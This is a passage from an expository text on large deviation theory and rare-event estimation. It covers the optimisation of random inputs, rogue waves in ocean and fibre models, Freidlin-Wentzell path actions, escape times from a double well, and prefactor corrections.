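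4. The plane that touches the event region at $\theta^*$ has the whole region on one side. In the mathematical literature, $\theta^*$ is then a dominating point. The vector $\eta^*$ points straight into the region, so $\eta^*\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)$ is never negative there. The average is therefore at most 1, and $P(z)\le e^{-I(\theta^*)}$.
5. The region is not too thin near $\theta^*$. Let $G(z,s)$ be the tilted probability of the part of the region within a distance $s$ of the touching plane. For some fixed $s$, $\ln G(z,s)$ must become negligible compared with $I(\theta^*)$. In that part the exponential factor is at least $e^{-|\eta^*|s}$, so $P(z)\ge e^{-I(\theta^*)}\,e^{-|\eta^*|s}\,G(z,s)$.

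In their preprint, Dematteis and colleagues state a stronger lower bound, without the factor $e^{-|\eta^*|s}$. That bound can't be right, because it fails for normal inputs with a linear observable. The conclusion still holds as long as $|\eta^*|$ grows more slowly than $I(\theta^*)$, as it does for normal and exponential inputs.

The upper bound holds at every threshold covered by the assumptions, so the estimate is known to err on the high side if the fourth assumption can be established. Without that assumption, the estimate can be far too low. One example has ten independent standard normal inputs, and the event is that $\theta$ lies at least 6 from the origin. The smallest rate is $6^2/2=18$, which gives an estimate of $1.5\times10^{-8}$, but the exact probability is $8.4\times10^{-5}$, about 5,500 times larger, because all directions are equally likely and their contributions add up.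 The ratio of the logarithms still tends to 1 as the distance grows, but it is only about 0.5 at a distance of 6.

The fifth assumption rules out the opposite error. Suppose two inputs are standard normal and the event region is a spike along the first axis, whose width at distance $x$ shrinks like $e^{-x^2/2}$. The rate at the spike's tip, at distance $z$, is $z^2/2$. The spike's narrowness adds roughly another $z^2/2$ to the exponent, so the true exponent is twice the estimated one.

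The half-space condition is sufficient but not necessary. An earlier paper, *Rogue Waves and Large Deviations in Deep Sea* (Dematteis, Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden, 2017), which covers only normal inputs, instead assumes that the closest point is isolated and that the curvature of the boundary stays below a fixed limit. The curvature then changes the factor in front of the exponential but not the exponent. Researchers rarely check these conditions for a real system, because $F$ is available only through a simulation. Dematteis and colleagues say that even the first assumption must be established case by case.

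### The algorithm

Searching only among inputs that reach the threshold is awkward, because nobody knows the shape of that set in advance. It is easier to reward the observable and search everywhere. For a fixed number $\nu>0$, the Lagrange multiplier, minimise

$$E(\theta)=I(\theta)-\nu f(u(T)).$$

Each step of the minimisation needs the gradient of $E$. With the equations written as $\partial_t u=b(u,\theta)$ and $u(0)=u_0(\theta)$, the procedure is as follows.

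1. Solve the equations forward from 0 to $T$ with the current $\theta$, and store the trajectory.
2. Solve the adjoint equation $\partial_t p=-(\partial_u b)^{\top}p$ backward in time, starting from $p(T)=\nu\,\partial_u f(u(T))$.
3. Assemble the gradient
$$\nabla E=\nabla I(\theta)-(\nabla_\theta u_0)^{\top}p(0)-\int_0^T(\partial_\theta b)^{\top}p\,dt.$$
4. Replace $\theta$ by $\theta-aB\nabla E$. A line search picks the step size $a$, and the matrix $B$ (the preconditioner) rescales the gradient.
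5. Repeat until the gradient vanishes. Record the pair $z=f(u(T))$ and $I(\theta)$, change $\nu$, and start again from the solution just found.

The adjoint variable $p(t)$ measures how much a small change to the state at time $t$ would change $\nu f$ at the final time. One backward solve gives the sensitivity of $\nu f$ to every input. The direct alternative tracks the sensitivity of the state to each input separately, so 182 inputs require 182 extra fields in the simulation. The adjoint method needs memory to store the forward trajectory, and its backward scheme must be the adjoint of the forward scheme, or the gradient will be slightly wrong.

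The linear system $\partial_t u=cu$, with a standard normal initial value $\theta$ and $f(u)=u$, illustrates these steps. The forward solve gives $u(T)=e^{cT}\theta$ and the backward solve gives $p(0)=\nu e^{cT}$. The gradient $\theta-\nu e^{cT}$ vanishes at $\theta=\nu e^{cT}$, where $z=\nu e^{2cT}$ and $I=\tfrac12z^2e^{-2cT}$. Varying $\nu$ gives $I$ throughout the tail, and the exponent matches the exact distribution of $u(T)$, which is normal with standard deviation $e^{cT}$.

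The ideal preconditioner is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of $E$, but finding it usually takes too much computation. For normal inputs, Dematteis and colleagues instead use the covariance matrix, which equals this inverse only at $\nu=0$. The approximation gets worse as $\nu$ grows, but it was good enough for all their examples. If it fails, they suggest quasi-Newton methods such as BFGS, which approximate the second derivatives from successive gradients.

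The search can fail in two ways that the optimiser does not detect. First, descent finds a local minimum, so if a more likely cause exists elsewhere, the reported exponent is too large and the event looks rarer than it is. It therefore makes sense to repeat the search from several starting points. Second, the sweep over $\nu$, like any Legendre transform, finds only thresholds at which the smallest rate, as a function of $z$, coincides with its convex hull. A jump in $z$ between two nearby values of $\nu$ is a sign that the sweep has skipped a range of thresholds. Replacing $f$ by an increasing function of $f$ leaves the events unchanged and can restore convexity.

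### Tests on an elastic rod

In the first test, Dematteis and colleagues divide a rod into 30 blocks, hold its left end, and pull on the right end with a steadily increasing force. The softness of each block (one over its stiffness) is an independent exponential variable. With a suitable initial velocity, the extension of the rod at time $T$ is proportional to the average softness of the blocks, so it has a gamma distribution, which gives the exact probability of a large extension.

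With $m$ for the mean softness, the rate function is the one for an exponential variable, summed over the blocks:

$$I(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{30}\Big(\frac{\theta_k}{m}-1-\ln\frac{\theta_k}{m}\Big).$$

For a given extension, the exponent is smallest when all blocks are equally soft. At $r$ times the mean extension, each $\theta_k$ then equals $rm$ and the minimum is $30(r-1-\ln r)$, which is 9.2 for $r=2$.

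| Extension, in multiples of the mean | Exponent | Estimate | Exact probability | Estimate divided by exact | Minus log of exact, divided by exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | $1.0\times10^{-4}$ | $6.9\times10^{-6}$ | 15 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 27.0 | $1.8\times10^{-12}$ | $6.4\times10^{-14}$ | 28 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 48.4 | $9.4\times10^{-22}$ | $2.3\times10^{-23}$ | 42 | 1.08 |

The estimates are all too high because the observable is linear, which makes the event region a half-space, so the upper bound applies. As with the coin, only the ratio of the logarithms approaches 1. Dematteis and colleagues also ran plain Monte Carlo with $2\times10^7$ rods. A sample of that size should contain about 140 rods stretched to twice the mean and almost certainly none stretched to three times the mean.

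The theorem does not strictly cover this example, because its second assumption requires $S(\eta)$ to be finite everywhere, and for exponential inputs it is finite only when every component of $\eta$ is below $1/m$. The exponent is still right, because the proof only uses a tilt with components $(1-1/r)/m$, which approach $1/m$ without reaching it. The same bound limits the multiplier in the algorithm. With $z$ measured in multiples of the mean extension, the multiplier is $\nu=30(1-1/r)$, so every threshold corresponds to a value of $\nu$ below 30. Above 30, the cost has no minimum and the descent diverges.

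The "most likely cause" $\theta^*$, which Dematteis and colleagues call the point of maximum likelihood, has the highest probability density in the event region when the inputs are normal. When they are exponential, as in this example, every combination of softnesses with the same total has the same density, and the equal-softness rod is the average of these combinations. A rod that stretches to twice the mean is rarely uniform, and its softest block is on average about four times as soft as the average block.

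A second set of tests has no exact solution. The inputs are now normal variables, which a formula converts to positive stiffnesses, and the pulling force follows various curves in time, some rising and some falling. The rod starts at rest and the force acts for one time unit, about the time a wave takes to travel the length of the rod. The optimiser's estimates agreed well with plain Monte Carlo on $2\times10^6$ rods down to the smallest probabilities that sample could estimate, and the optimiser also gave estimates for much smaller probabilities.

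In the minimisers, only the right half of the rod is soft, because a signal from the pulled end has no time to travel further and return. The left half keeps its typical stiffness, since a different stiffness there would be less probable and would not increase the extension. If the force is strongest early, the softest part lies further from the pulled end. Of the force curves tested, a constant force made large extensions most likely.

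Dematteis and colleagues then collected the simulated rods that passed the threshold and found that their mean matched the minimiser. They split the scatter around the mean into the part along $\eta^*$, the direction that helps to reach the threshold, and the part perpendicular to it. Along $\eta^*$ the scatter shrank in proportion to $1/|\eta^*|$ as the events became more extreme, but in the other directions it was as large as for ordinary rods. So extreme events resemble each other only in the combination of inputs that matters for the observable, and a single failed rod may show little of the pattern.

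### Rogue waves in a simulated ocean

Oceanographers call a wave a rogue wave if its height from crest to trough is more than twice the significant wave height, which is four times the standard deviation of the surface elevation. Explanations of such waves invoke either linear focusing, in which many waves happen to come into phase at one place, or nonlinear focusing, in which a wave group grows by drawing energy from its neighbours. The optimisation requires no assumption about which mechanism is at work, since it only searches for the most likely initial sea state that leads to a rogue wave.

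In the ocean study, Dematteis and colleagues model a train of waves moving in one direction with a modified nonlinear Schrödinger equation, a standard model for the wave envelope. The initial sea is a sum of 23 wave components with normally distributed random amplitudes, and its spectrum approximates measurements from the North Sea. The observable is the largest height of the envelope along 4.5 km of sea. They study a rough sea with a significant wave height of 3.3 m and a high sea with a significant wave height of 8.2 m, and check their results against $10^6$ Monte Carlo simulations.

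The two methods agreed over about five orders of magnitude in probability. In the rough sea, the probability of an envelope height of 6 m rose from about $10^{-10}$ at the start to about $10^{-5}$ after 20 minutes, purely through the dynamics. The probabilities stopped changing after about 10 minutes in the rough sea and 3 minutes in the high sea. This helps with an obvious objection, that a real sea is not normally distributed in its tail. The precursors that the optimiser finds are waves of ordinary height arranged in an unusual shape, so the input distribution has to be right for those, and the equations produce the extreme part. (If it is wrong there as well, the estimate is wrong too.)

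The settling time also converts a probability at one moment into a waiting time. Dematteis and colleagues treat 10-minute stretches in the rough sea as independent, each with a probability of 0.011 that the envelope reaches 4 m somewhere in the 4.5 km. Eleven hours contain 66 such stretches, so the chance of reaching 4 m at least once is $1-0.989^{66}$, or about 50%. After 30 hours it is about 85%.

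The wave problem breaks the half-space assumption in an instructive way. A rogue wave can rise anywhere along the stretch at the same cost, so the minimiser has many shifted copies of itself, and these lie on the wrong side of the touching plane. In a short stretch this matters little. Over a long one, the estimate falls behind, because the cheapest single wave costs the same however much sea there is, while the number of places for it keeps growing. Dematteis and colleagues correct for this by dividing the sea into $N$ stretches and treating them as independent:

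$$P_N(z)=1-\big(1-P(z)\big)^N.$$

If the probability for one stretch is $10^{-5}$, the probability for 100 stretches, or about 450 km of sea, is $10^{-3}$. The formula held in simulations of up to eight stretches.

### Light in optical fibres

The same type of equation describes the envelope of a light beam in an optical fibre, where rogue waves are brief flashes of extreme power. Dematteis and colleagues searched over 182 real-valued inputs, ran $10^6$ simulations for each Monte Carlo comparison, and tested four combinations of mean power and spectral width. The large deviation estimates again agreed well with Monte Carlo in the tail. Extreme flashes became more likely with distance along the fibre, over roughly the length that theory predicts for a small hump to grow into a pulse.

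For this system, one calculation covers many values of the mean power and spectral width. The mean power only scales the random input, so changing it multiplies the exponent by a constant. Halving the mean power squares the estimated probability of a given output amplitude, for example from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-10}$. Changes in spectral width can be handled by rescaling length and time.

The study also compared the minimiser with the Peregrine soliton, an exact solution of the equation in which a single peak rises from a flat background to three times the background's height and then sinks back. Several researchers had proposed the soliton as the universal form of a rogue wave. Near the peak, the soliton, the minimiser and the average simulated event had nearly the same shape. Away from the peak, the minimiser matched the simulations much more closely than the soliton did. The soliton also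 has no associated probability and is the same for every random background.

### Waves in a tank

All these tests compare the method with simulations of the equation it uses. A laboratory experiment can also test the equation itself. *Experimental Evidence of Hydrodynamic Instantons* (Dematteis, Grafke and colleagues, 2019) uses data from a 270 m wave flume in Norway, where a wave maker at one end sent random waves down the tank and 19 probes recorded their height. ("Instanton" is what physicists call the minimiser and the trajectory that follows from it.) The experiment covered three regimes, from almost linear to strongly nonlinear, with five 25-minute recordings of each.

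| Regime | Significant wave height | Nonlinear relative to linear energy | Threshold, in significant wave heights | Events at the 45 m probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost linear | 0.11 m | 0.15 | 1.0 | 78 |
| Intermediate | 0.13 m | 1.13 | 1.1 | 99 |
| Strongly nonlinear | 0.15 m | 2.23 | 1.2 | 88 |

For each regime, Dematteis and colleagues averaged the recorded events and traced them back to the probes nearer the wave maker. They then computed the most likely wave from the spectrum at the wave maker and the nonlinear Schrödinger equation. The computed wave closely matched the average event in all three regimes, both at the peak and as it built up, with little scatter near the peak.

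The match settles part of the dispute about mechanisms, at least for waves in a long narrow tank. In the almost linear regime, the minimiser agreed with linear theory's prediction that an extreme wave has the shape of the sea's autocorrelation function. In the strongly nonlinear regime, it approached the Peregrine soliton near the peak, where linear theory failed. In the intermediate regime, it had features of both. The same minimisation therefore covers cases that previously needed two theories.

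The experiment is good evidence that the minimiser describes how large waves form, but weaker evidence for the predicted probabilities. Large waves in the tank broke, which cut off the tail of the measured distribution, and the equation does not include breaking. Dematteis and colleagues report reasonable agreement in the intermediate regime, but they say its accuracy is hard to quantify and that they trust the predicted shapes more than the predicted probabilities. The events were also not very rare. Between 78 and 99 passed the probe in 125 minutes, or one every minute or two, so they provide much less evidence about a probability of $10^{-9}$.

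### A theorem for the full water-wave equations

The Schrödinger equations are approximations, and for the waves the large deviation estimate rested on numerical agreement. A proof for a more accurate model now exists. Berti, Grande and colleagues (2025), in *Rogue waves and large deviations for 2D pure gravity deep water waves*, treat the full equations for waves on infinitely deep water, with one horizontal direction and a smooth, normally distributed initial sea. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the initial surface, they prove that the probability of a crest of height $c$ somewhere at time $t$ satisfies

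$$\mathbb{P}(\text{crest}\ge c)\approx e^{-c^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

in the limit where $c$ is small in the units of the equations but $\sigma$ is much smaller still.

The surface does not stay normally distributed as it evolves, which makes the analysis difficult. Berti and colleagues therefore follow the phases of the wave components and compute the probability that they nearly line up at time $t$. They show that the probability of a rogue wave with any fixed number of leading phases nearly aligned has the same exponent as the probability of a rogue wave in general. This supports linear focusing as the dominant mechanism in their regime, although it doesn't exclude other mechanisms that are equally likely to leading order.

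The result holds for times up to slightly less than $c^{-3}$. Beyond that, existing theory no longer guarantees that a smooth solution exists, and resonances between waves might make large crests more likely. Within the time limit, the exponent is the same as for the initial sea. In the simulated rough sea, the dynamics raised the probability of a 6 m envelope by five orders of magnitude. The two findings are compatible because the theorem concerns the limit of gentle waves, where nonlinear focusing does not affect the leading exponent. The theorem therefore justifies the large deviation estimate for the full equations where the linear answer is already right. For steeper waves, where the optimiser changes the answer most, the evidence for the estimate is still numerical and experimental.

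## Finding the most likely path under small random forcing

In the rod and wave problems chance enters only once, through the inputs. If small random kicks act on the system throughout its motion, the optimiser has to search over whole paths. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell worked out the large deviation theory for this case around 1970. The model is the one from the first section, with $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ in place of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$:

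$$dx = b(x)\,dt+\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,dW.$$

The extra 2 simplifies the formulas for motion in a potential, but both conventions are common. Confusing them doubles or halves the exponent, so the convention is the first thing to check in any published formula.

### From a noise path to the action

Suppose first that there is no drift, and divide time into short steps $\Delta t$. The increment $\Delta W$ of a Brownian motion over one step has a probability density proportional to $e^{-|\Delta W|^2/(2\Delta t)}$. For $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,W$ to follow a smooth curve $\varphi$, each increment must be close to $\varphi'\Delta t/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, which contributes a factor $e^{-|\varphi'|^2\Delta t/(4\varepsilon)}$. The increments are independent, so the factors multiply:

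$$\mathbb{P}\big(\sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,W\text{ stays close to }\varphi\big)\approx\exp\Big(-\frac1{4\varepsilon}\int_0^T|\varphi'|^2\,dt\Big).$$

Schilder proved this in 1966. With a drift, the noise only has to supply the part of the velocity that the drift does not, namely $x'-b(x)$. Putting this in place of $\varphi'$ gives the action of Freidlin and Wentzell,

$$S_T(x)=\frac14\int_0^T|x'-b(x)|^2\,dt,\qquad \mathbb{P}(\text{path close to }x)\approx e^{-S_T(x)/\varepsilon}.$$

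The action is the rate function for paths, and it is zero only along solutions of the noise-free equation. For an event made up of many paths, such as "the observable is at least $z$ at time $T$", the exponent is the smallest action among those paths. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, states the exact version, with the same two inequalities for open and closed sets as the general large deviation principle.

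The formula assumes a known drift and weak noise of known structure, here Gaussian, memoryless and equally strong in all directions. For noise whose strength varies with direction or position, *Large Deviations in Stochastic Dynamics* (Cirigliano, Piñeros and colleagues, 2026) gives the integrand as $\frac14(x'-b)\cdot D^{-1}(x'-b)$, where $D$ is a covariance matrix. A push in a direction with little noise then adds a lot to the integral, which makes the path less likely. In a direction with no noise, the path must follow the drift exactly.

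Gaussian noise is often an approximation to many small random events, such as chemical reactions or births and deaths. The approximation works for ordinary fluctuations but can fail for rare, large ones. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, compares the action per unit time with and without this approximation for a population that changes by single births and deaths. At high speed $v$, the true action per unit time grows like $|v|\log|v|$, while the Gaussian approximation grows like $v^2$. The Gaussian model therefore greatly underestimates the probability of fast excursions.

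### A linear example with an exact answer

Let $b=-gx$, so that the drift pulls the state back to zero at rate $g$. How likely is it that the state, starting at zero, reaches $z$ at time $T$? Setting the first variation of the action to zero gives $x''=g^2x$, and the solution with the right endpoints is

$$x(t)=z\,\frac{\sinh gt}{\sinh gT}.$$

Along this path $x'+gx=gz\,e^{gt}/\sinh gT$, so the push from the noise grows exponentially towards the end. Squaring and integrating gives

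$$S_T=\frac{g z^2}{2\,(1-e^{-2gT})}.$$

The process is Gaussian, and its exact variance at time $T$ is $\varepsilon(1-e^{-2gT})/g$. The exponent of its density at $z$ is $-z^2$ divided by twice this variance, which equals $-S_T/\varepsilon$. The mean path of all trajectories that end at $z$ also matches the most likely path. Its position at time $t$ is $z$ times the ratio of the covariance of $x(t)$ and $x(T)$ to the variance of $x(T)$. This ratio equals $\sinh gt/\sinh gT$ for every $\varepsilon$.

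Shortening the deadline raises the action. With unlimited time the action falls to $gz^2/2$. At $gT=1$ it is 16% higher, and at $gT=0.1$ it is 5.5 times as high. If the long-time exponent is 25, the 16% increase means that a calculation with $gT=1$ gives 28.9 and understates the long-run probability by a factor of 50.

### The quasi-potential and the time to escape

Now let the system rest at a stable point $x_*$ and ask what it costs to reach a point $y$ with no deadline. The answer is the quasi-potential,

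$$Q(y)=\inf_{T>0}\;\min_{x(0)=x_*,\;x(T)=y}S_T(x).$$

If the drift is the downhill slope of a potential, $b=-\nabla V$, expanding the square gives

$$S_T=\frac14\int_0^T|x'-\nabla V|^2\,dt+V(x(T))-V(x(0)).$$

The integral is zero if the path climbs at the speed at which it would fall without forcing, $x'=+\nabla V$. So within the valley around $x_*$, $Q(y)=V(y)-V(x_*)$, and the most likely path from $x_*$ up to $y$ is the unforced path from $y$ down to $x_*$, run backwards. The climb takes infinite time because the slope vanishes at $x_*$.

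The quasi-potential also gives the time to escape from a region around $x_*$ that the drift alone would never leave. If $\bar Q$ is the smallest value of $Q$ on the boundary, the mean escape time $\mathbb{E}\tau$ satisfies

$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\varepsilon\ln\mathbb{E}\tau=\bar Q.$$

Berglund's sketch of the proof treats escape as a series of attempts. In each time interval of some fixed length, the system escapes with probability close to $e^{-\bar Q/\varepsilon}$, and after a failure it soon returns to the neighbourhood of $x_*$ before the next attempt. The number of attempts is then roughly geometric, with mean $e^{\bar Q/\varepsilon}$. The starting point does not affect the result, because its influence is lost long before the system escapes. The repeated attempts also explain why the waiting time becomes exponentially distributed, so that the probability of an escape within time $t$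 is about $1-e^{-t/\mathbb{E}\tau}$. If the lowest boundary point is unique, nearly all escapes happen close to it.

### A ball in a double well

For example, $V(x)=x^4/4-x^2/2$ has minima at $x=\pm1$ and a barrier of height $1/4$ between them at $x=0$. At $\varepsilon=0.02$, the exponential factor is $e^{0.25/0.02}=e^{12.5}$, or about $2.7\times10^5$.

That number is not yet a time, since the theory leaves out the prefactor, which carries the units. In one dimension Kramers' formula supplies it. With $x_s$ for the top of the barrier, the mean time to reach the other well is

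$$\mathbb{E}\tau\approx\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{V''(x_*)\,|V''(x_s)|}}\;e^{[V(x_s)-V(x_*)]/\varepsilon}.$$

Here the curvatures are 2 and −1, the prefactor is $2\pi/\sqrt2=4.44$, and the mean exit time is $1.2\times10^6$. If "exit" means reaching the top of the barrier rather than crossing it, the mean time is half as long, because from the top the ball is equally likely to fall to either side.

Berglund also gives a double integral for the exact mean time in one dimension. Evaluating it for the passage from one minimum to the other shows how good the two estimates are:

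| $\varepsilon$ | Barrier divided by $\varepsilon$ | Exponential factor | Kramers' formula | Exact mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 12 | 54 | 66 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 148 | 659 | 730 |
| 0.02 | 12.5 | $2.7\times10^5$ | $1.19\times10^6$ | $1.23\times10^6$ |
| 0.01 | 25 | $7.2\times10^{10}$ | $3.20\times10^{11}$ | $3.25\times10^{11}$ |

The bare exponential underestimates the mean wait by a factor of four to six throughout. The prefactor it omits does not depend on $\varepsilon$, whereas the error for the coin kept growing with $n$. Kramers' formula, which includes the prefactor, is within about 20% of the mean wait even at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from $0.02$ to $0.01$ makes the mean wait about 260,000 times longer. At $\varepsilon=0.02$, the chance of a switch within 1,000 time units is about 0.0008.

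### When the drift is not a gradient

Most models of fluids, ecosystems and climate have no potential. The action and the escape-time theorem still hold, but $Q$ no longer comes for free. Where it is smooth, it solves

$$b\cdot\nabla Q+|\nabla Q|^2=0,$$

which is equivalent to splitting the drift into $b=-\nabla Q+\ell$, with $\ell$ perpendicular to $\nabla Q$. The part $\ell$ carries the state around the landscape without moving it up or down. On the most likely way up, the noise reverses the first part and leaves the second alone, so $x'=+\nabla Q+\ell$. The way up is then in general a different curve from the way down.

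An exercise in Touchette's notes shows that adding a force to the drift $-\nabla V$ does not change the quasi-potential in the special case where the force is everywhere perpendicular to $\nabla V$.

The standard test problem is a two-dimensional extension of the double well, due to Maier and Stein, in which a parameter $\beta$ sets how far the drift is from a gradient:

$$b=\big(x_1-x_1^3-(\beta+1)\,x_1x_2^2,\;\;-(1+x_1^2)\,x_2\big).$$

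On the axis $x_2=0$ this is the double well again, so the straight path to the saddle has action $1/4$ for every $\beta$. Yan computed the minimisers numerically and found that the straight path has the least action up to $\beta=3$. Beyond that, the best path leaves the axis, reaches the saddle along a curve and then follows the axis on the far side. For $\beta$ between 0 and 3 the drift is not a gradient, yet the paths in the two directions coincide, so coinciding paths don't prove that a potential exists.

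Without a potential, it is also harder to tell which of two stable states a system will spend more time near. The speed of recovery from a small disturbance is a poor guide. In a model of plankton and their grazers, Yan found that state B recovers about twice as fast as state A, but a long simulation spent more than 64% of its time near A. When the noise is weak, which of the two states dominates depends on the minimum action for the transition in each direction. As $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, $\varepsilon$ times the logarithm of the ratio of time spent in A to time spent in B tends to the minimum action for going from A to B minus the minimum action for going back.

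### How to compute the path

The minimum action method minimizes the action directly. It represents the path by its values at a few hundred times between 0 and $T$, replaces the integral with a sum, and lowers the sum by gradient descent or a quasi-Newton method with both endpoints held fixed. Weaker noise requires smaller time steps. According to *First-order convergence of finite-difference approximations to the minimum action* (2026), the error in the minimum action is proportional to the step size when the noise strength depends on the state. At $\varepsilon=0.02$, an error of 0.01 in the action changes the estimated probability by a factor of 1.6.

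A fixed $T$ is a nuisance for escape problems, where the best path takes forever and most of the points pile up near the ends, hardly moving. The geometric minimum action method removes time from the problem. *An Ordered Line Integral Method for Computing the Quasi-potential* (2018) gives the derivation, which rests on the inequality $|x'|^2+|b|^2\ge2|x'||b|$. In the convention used here it leads to

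$$S_T\ge\frac12\int_0^T\big(|x'||b|-x'\cdot b\big)\,dt,$$

with equality if the path moves at the speed of the drift, $|x'|=|b|$. The right-hand side depends only on the shape of the curve, so a finite number of points, evenly spaced along its length, can describe an infinitely long journey. The algorithm alternates between moving the curve downhill in this new action and spacing the points evenly again. In the double well, the integrand is $2|x'||V'|$ on the way up, which gives $1/4$, and zero on the way down.

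Both methods need a known endpoint. For a tail probability, only the value of an observable $F$ at time $T$ matters, and the rest of the final state is free. Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden then minimise $S_T-\lambda F(x(T))$ for a chosen $\lambda$ by going forward and backward in time:

1. Guess a path, for example the noise-free one.
2. Solve $\theta'=-(\nabla b)^\top\theta$ backward from $\theta(T)=\lambda\nabla F(x(T))$, with $\nabla b$ evaluated on the current path.
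3. Solve $x'=b(x)+2\theta$ forward from the given starting point.
4. Repeat until the path settles. Record $z=F(x(T))$ and $S_T=\int|\theta|^2dt$, then change $\lambda$.

The variable $\theta$ plays the role of the adjoint variable in the search over random inputs, and here $2\theta$ is also the forcing that the noise must supply. In the linear example with $F(x)=x$, step 2 gives $\theta=\lambda e^{-g(T-t)}$ for any initial guess, so one pass recovers the formula for $S_T$. In nonlinear problems the iteration amounts to gradient descent with step length 1, and Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden find that it almost always needs an adjustable step to converge. An existing simulation code can usually do the forward solve. If the trajectory of a large fluid simulation does not fit in memory, the code can save a few checkpoints and recompute the rest.

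| Problem | Suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Both endpoints and the duration fixed | Minimum action method | Converges slowly if the best duration is long |
| Transition between two states, no deadline | Geometric minimum action method | One pair of states per run |
| Observable at time $T$ must reach a threshold | Forward–backward iteration | $z$ follows from $\lambda$, and a sweep can skip thresholds |
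| Two or three dimensions, whole landscape wanted | Ordered upwind method, which solves for $Q$ on a grid | The grid grows exponentially with dimension |

The choice of method can also depend on the noise. The first two methods use the inverse of the noise covariance, which doesn't exist if only some components are forced. The forward–backward iteration avoids this problem because it never inverts the covariance.

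### Steep fronts in a model fluid

Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden applied these ideas to the stochastic Burgers equation, a one-dimensional test bed for turbulence. Random forcing adds energy at large scales, and the nonlinear term transfers it to small scales, where viscosity removes it. The rare event they studied is a very steep negative velocity gradient at one point in space when the fluid is in its long-run state.

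The long-run state puts no limit on how long the path can take, so the correct duration is infinite. With $T=10$ and $T=100$, the computed velocity profile had extra maxima that were artefacts of the short duration. They disappeared at $T=1{,}000$ and in a geometric version of the forward–backward iteration. Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden measured the numerical error with a quantity that should be zero along the whole path when time is unlimited ($b\cdot\theta+|\theta|^2$ in the convention above). With the same number of points, the geometric version was about $10^4$ times more accurate. This comparison tests the optimiser but does not show that the predicted probabilities are right.

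The same review applies the method to a six-equation model of large-scale atmospheric flow. The model has a "zonal" state, with flow along the lines of latitude, and a "blocked" state of the kind that keeps weather systems in place. The most likely path into the blocked state is not the reverse of the path out, although both pass through the same saddle. The path in has a larger action than the path out, so under weak noise the model spends nearly all its time in the zonal state. (One figure caption in the review draws the opposite conclusion from the same action values.) The model is too simple for forecasting, but it shows that the method can determine which of two weather regimes is more likely without simulating transitions between them.

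### How the estimate goes wrong

Like the search over random inputs, all the methods above except the grid-based one can settle on a local minimum. *The Most Probable Transition Paths of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2021) points out that satisfying the equation for a stationary action is necessary but not sufficient for a path to be the most probable. In the Maier–Stein problem with $\beta>3$, a search that starts from the straight line between the wells never leaves it and so misses the most probable path, because the problem is symmetric about the axis and the algorithm preserves the symmetry. Repeating the search from several starting curves helps only if some of them leave the axis.

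There may also be more than one likely path. For $\beta>3$ the most likely path has a mirror image with the same action, so the two routes are equally likely. The exponent is unaffected, but someone who looks only at the computed path would miss half the escapes. Paths with slightly higher action also matter at realistic noise levels. At $\varepsilon=0.02$, paths with actions 0.25 and 0.27 and equal prefactors account for about 73% and 27% of the events. The path with the lowest action may not even be the typical one. Yan cites simulations of plane Couette flow, the flow between two sliding plates, in which the observed transitions to turbulence did not follow the lowest-action path.

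Stronger noise can change the most probable path. For a fixed noise strength, *Data-driven method to learn the most probable transition pathway* (2021) uses the Onsager–Machlup functional, which adds a term with the divergence of the drift to the action. In the linear example the divergence is constant, so the added term doesn't affect which path is most probable, and the path found there was exact for every $\varepsilon$. In the double well the divergence varies, and the correction grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

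Moderate noise is often harmless, though. Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden simulated about five million trajectories of a predator–prey model with typical populations of only 200 to 250, and selected those in which the prey became unusually abundant. These clustered around the computed path, both for a deadline of 1 time unit and for one of 10, although the two paths were quite different. (The simulations used Gaussian noise as well, so they do not test that approximation.)

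A check that takes little computation is to simulate at noise levels strong enough for escapes to be common and plot the logarithm of the mean escape time against $1/\varepsilon$. If the theory applies and the optimiser has found the right path, the slope should approach the computed action. In the double well, the exact times at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $0.05$ give a slope of 0.24, compared with a barrier of 0.25. A slope well below the computed action suggests that the optimiser missed an escape path with lower action.

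## Turning an exponent into a probability

For a standard normal variable and a threshold of $z=5$, the rate function is $z^2/2=12.5$, and $e^{-12.5}$ is about $3.7\times10^{-6}$. The exact tail probability is $2.9\times10^{-7}$. Anyone who reports the exponential as the probability is wrong by a factor of 13, even with a perfect rate function. The leading term of the normal tail,

$$P(z)\approx\frac{1}{z\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2},$$

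gives $3.0\times10^{-7}$, which is 4% too high. At $z=10$ the bare exponential is 25 times too high, while this formula is within 1%.

The same prefactor accounts for most of the error in the process with memory, where $e^{-20}$ was 18 times too high. The threshold in that process was 6.34 standard deviations from the mean, so leaving out the prefactor makes the estimate too high by a factor of $6.34\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 16.

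With many inputs and nonlinear equations, the prefactor also depends on the shape of the event region around the most likely point. Three fields worked out the same correction under different names: the second-order reliability method in engineering, precise Laplace asymptotics in mathematics, and the instanton method with one-loop corrections in physics (Schorlepp and Grafke, 2025, *Scalability of the second-order reliability method for stochastic differential equations*).

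### Distance and curvature

Suppose the inputs are $n$ independent standard normal variables. (Inputs with another distribution can often be written as functions of normal ones, and those functions then become part of $F$.) Let $r$ be the distance from the origin to the most likely point $\theta^*$, so the rate is $r^2/2$. *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory* (Tong, Vanden-Eijnden and Stadler, 2020) derives the correction in four steps.

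1. Measure positions from $\theta^*$, with $s$ for the distance outward along the line from the origin and $y_1,\dots,y_{n-1}$ for the distances across it. Replace the boundary of the event region by the paraboloid $s=-\tfrac12\sum\kappa_i y_i^2$. A positive curvature $\kappa_i$ means that the boundary bends back towards the origin.
2. The density is proportional to $e^{-(r+s)^2/2-|y|^2/2}$. For large $r$ it falls off so fast in $s$ that the $s^2$ term hardly matters. Dropping it leaves $e^{-r^2/2-rs-|y|^2/2}$.
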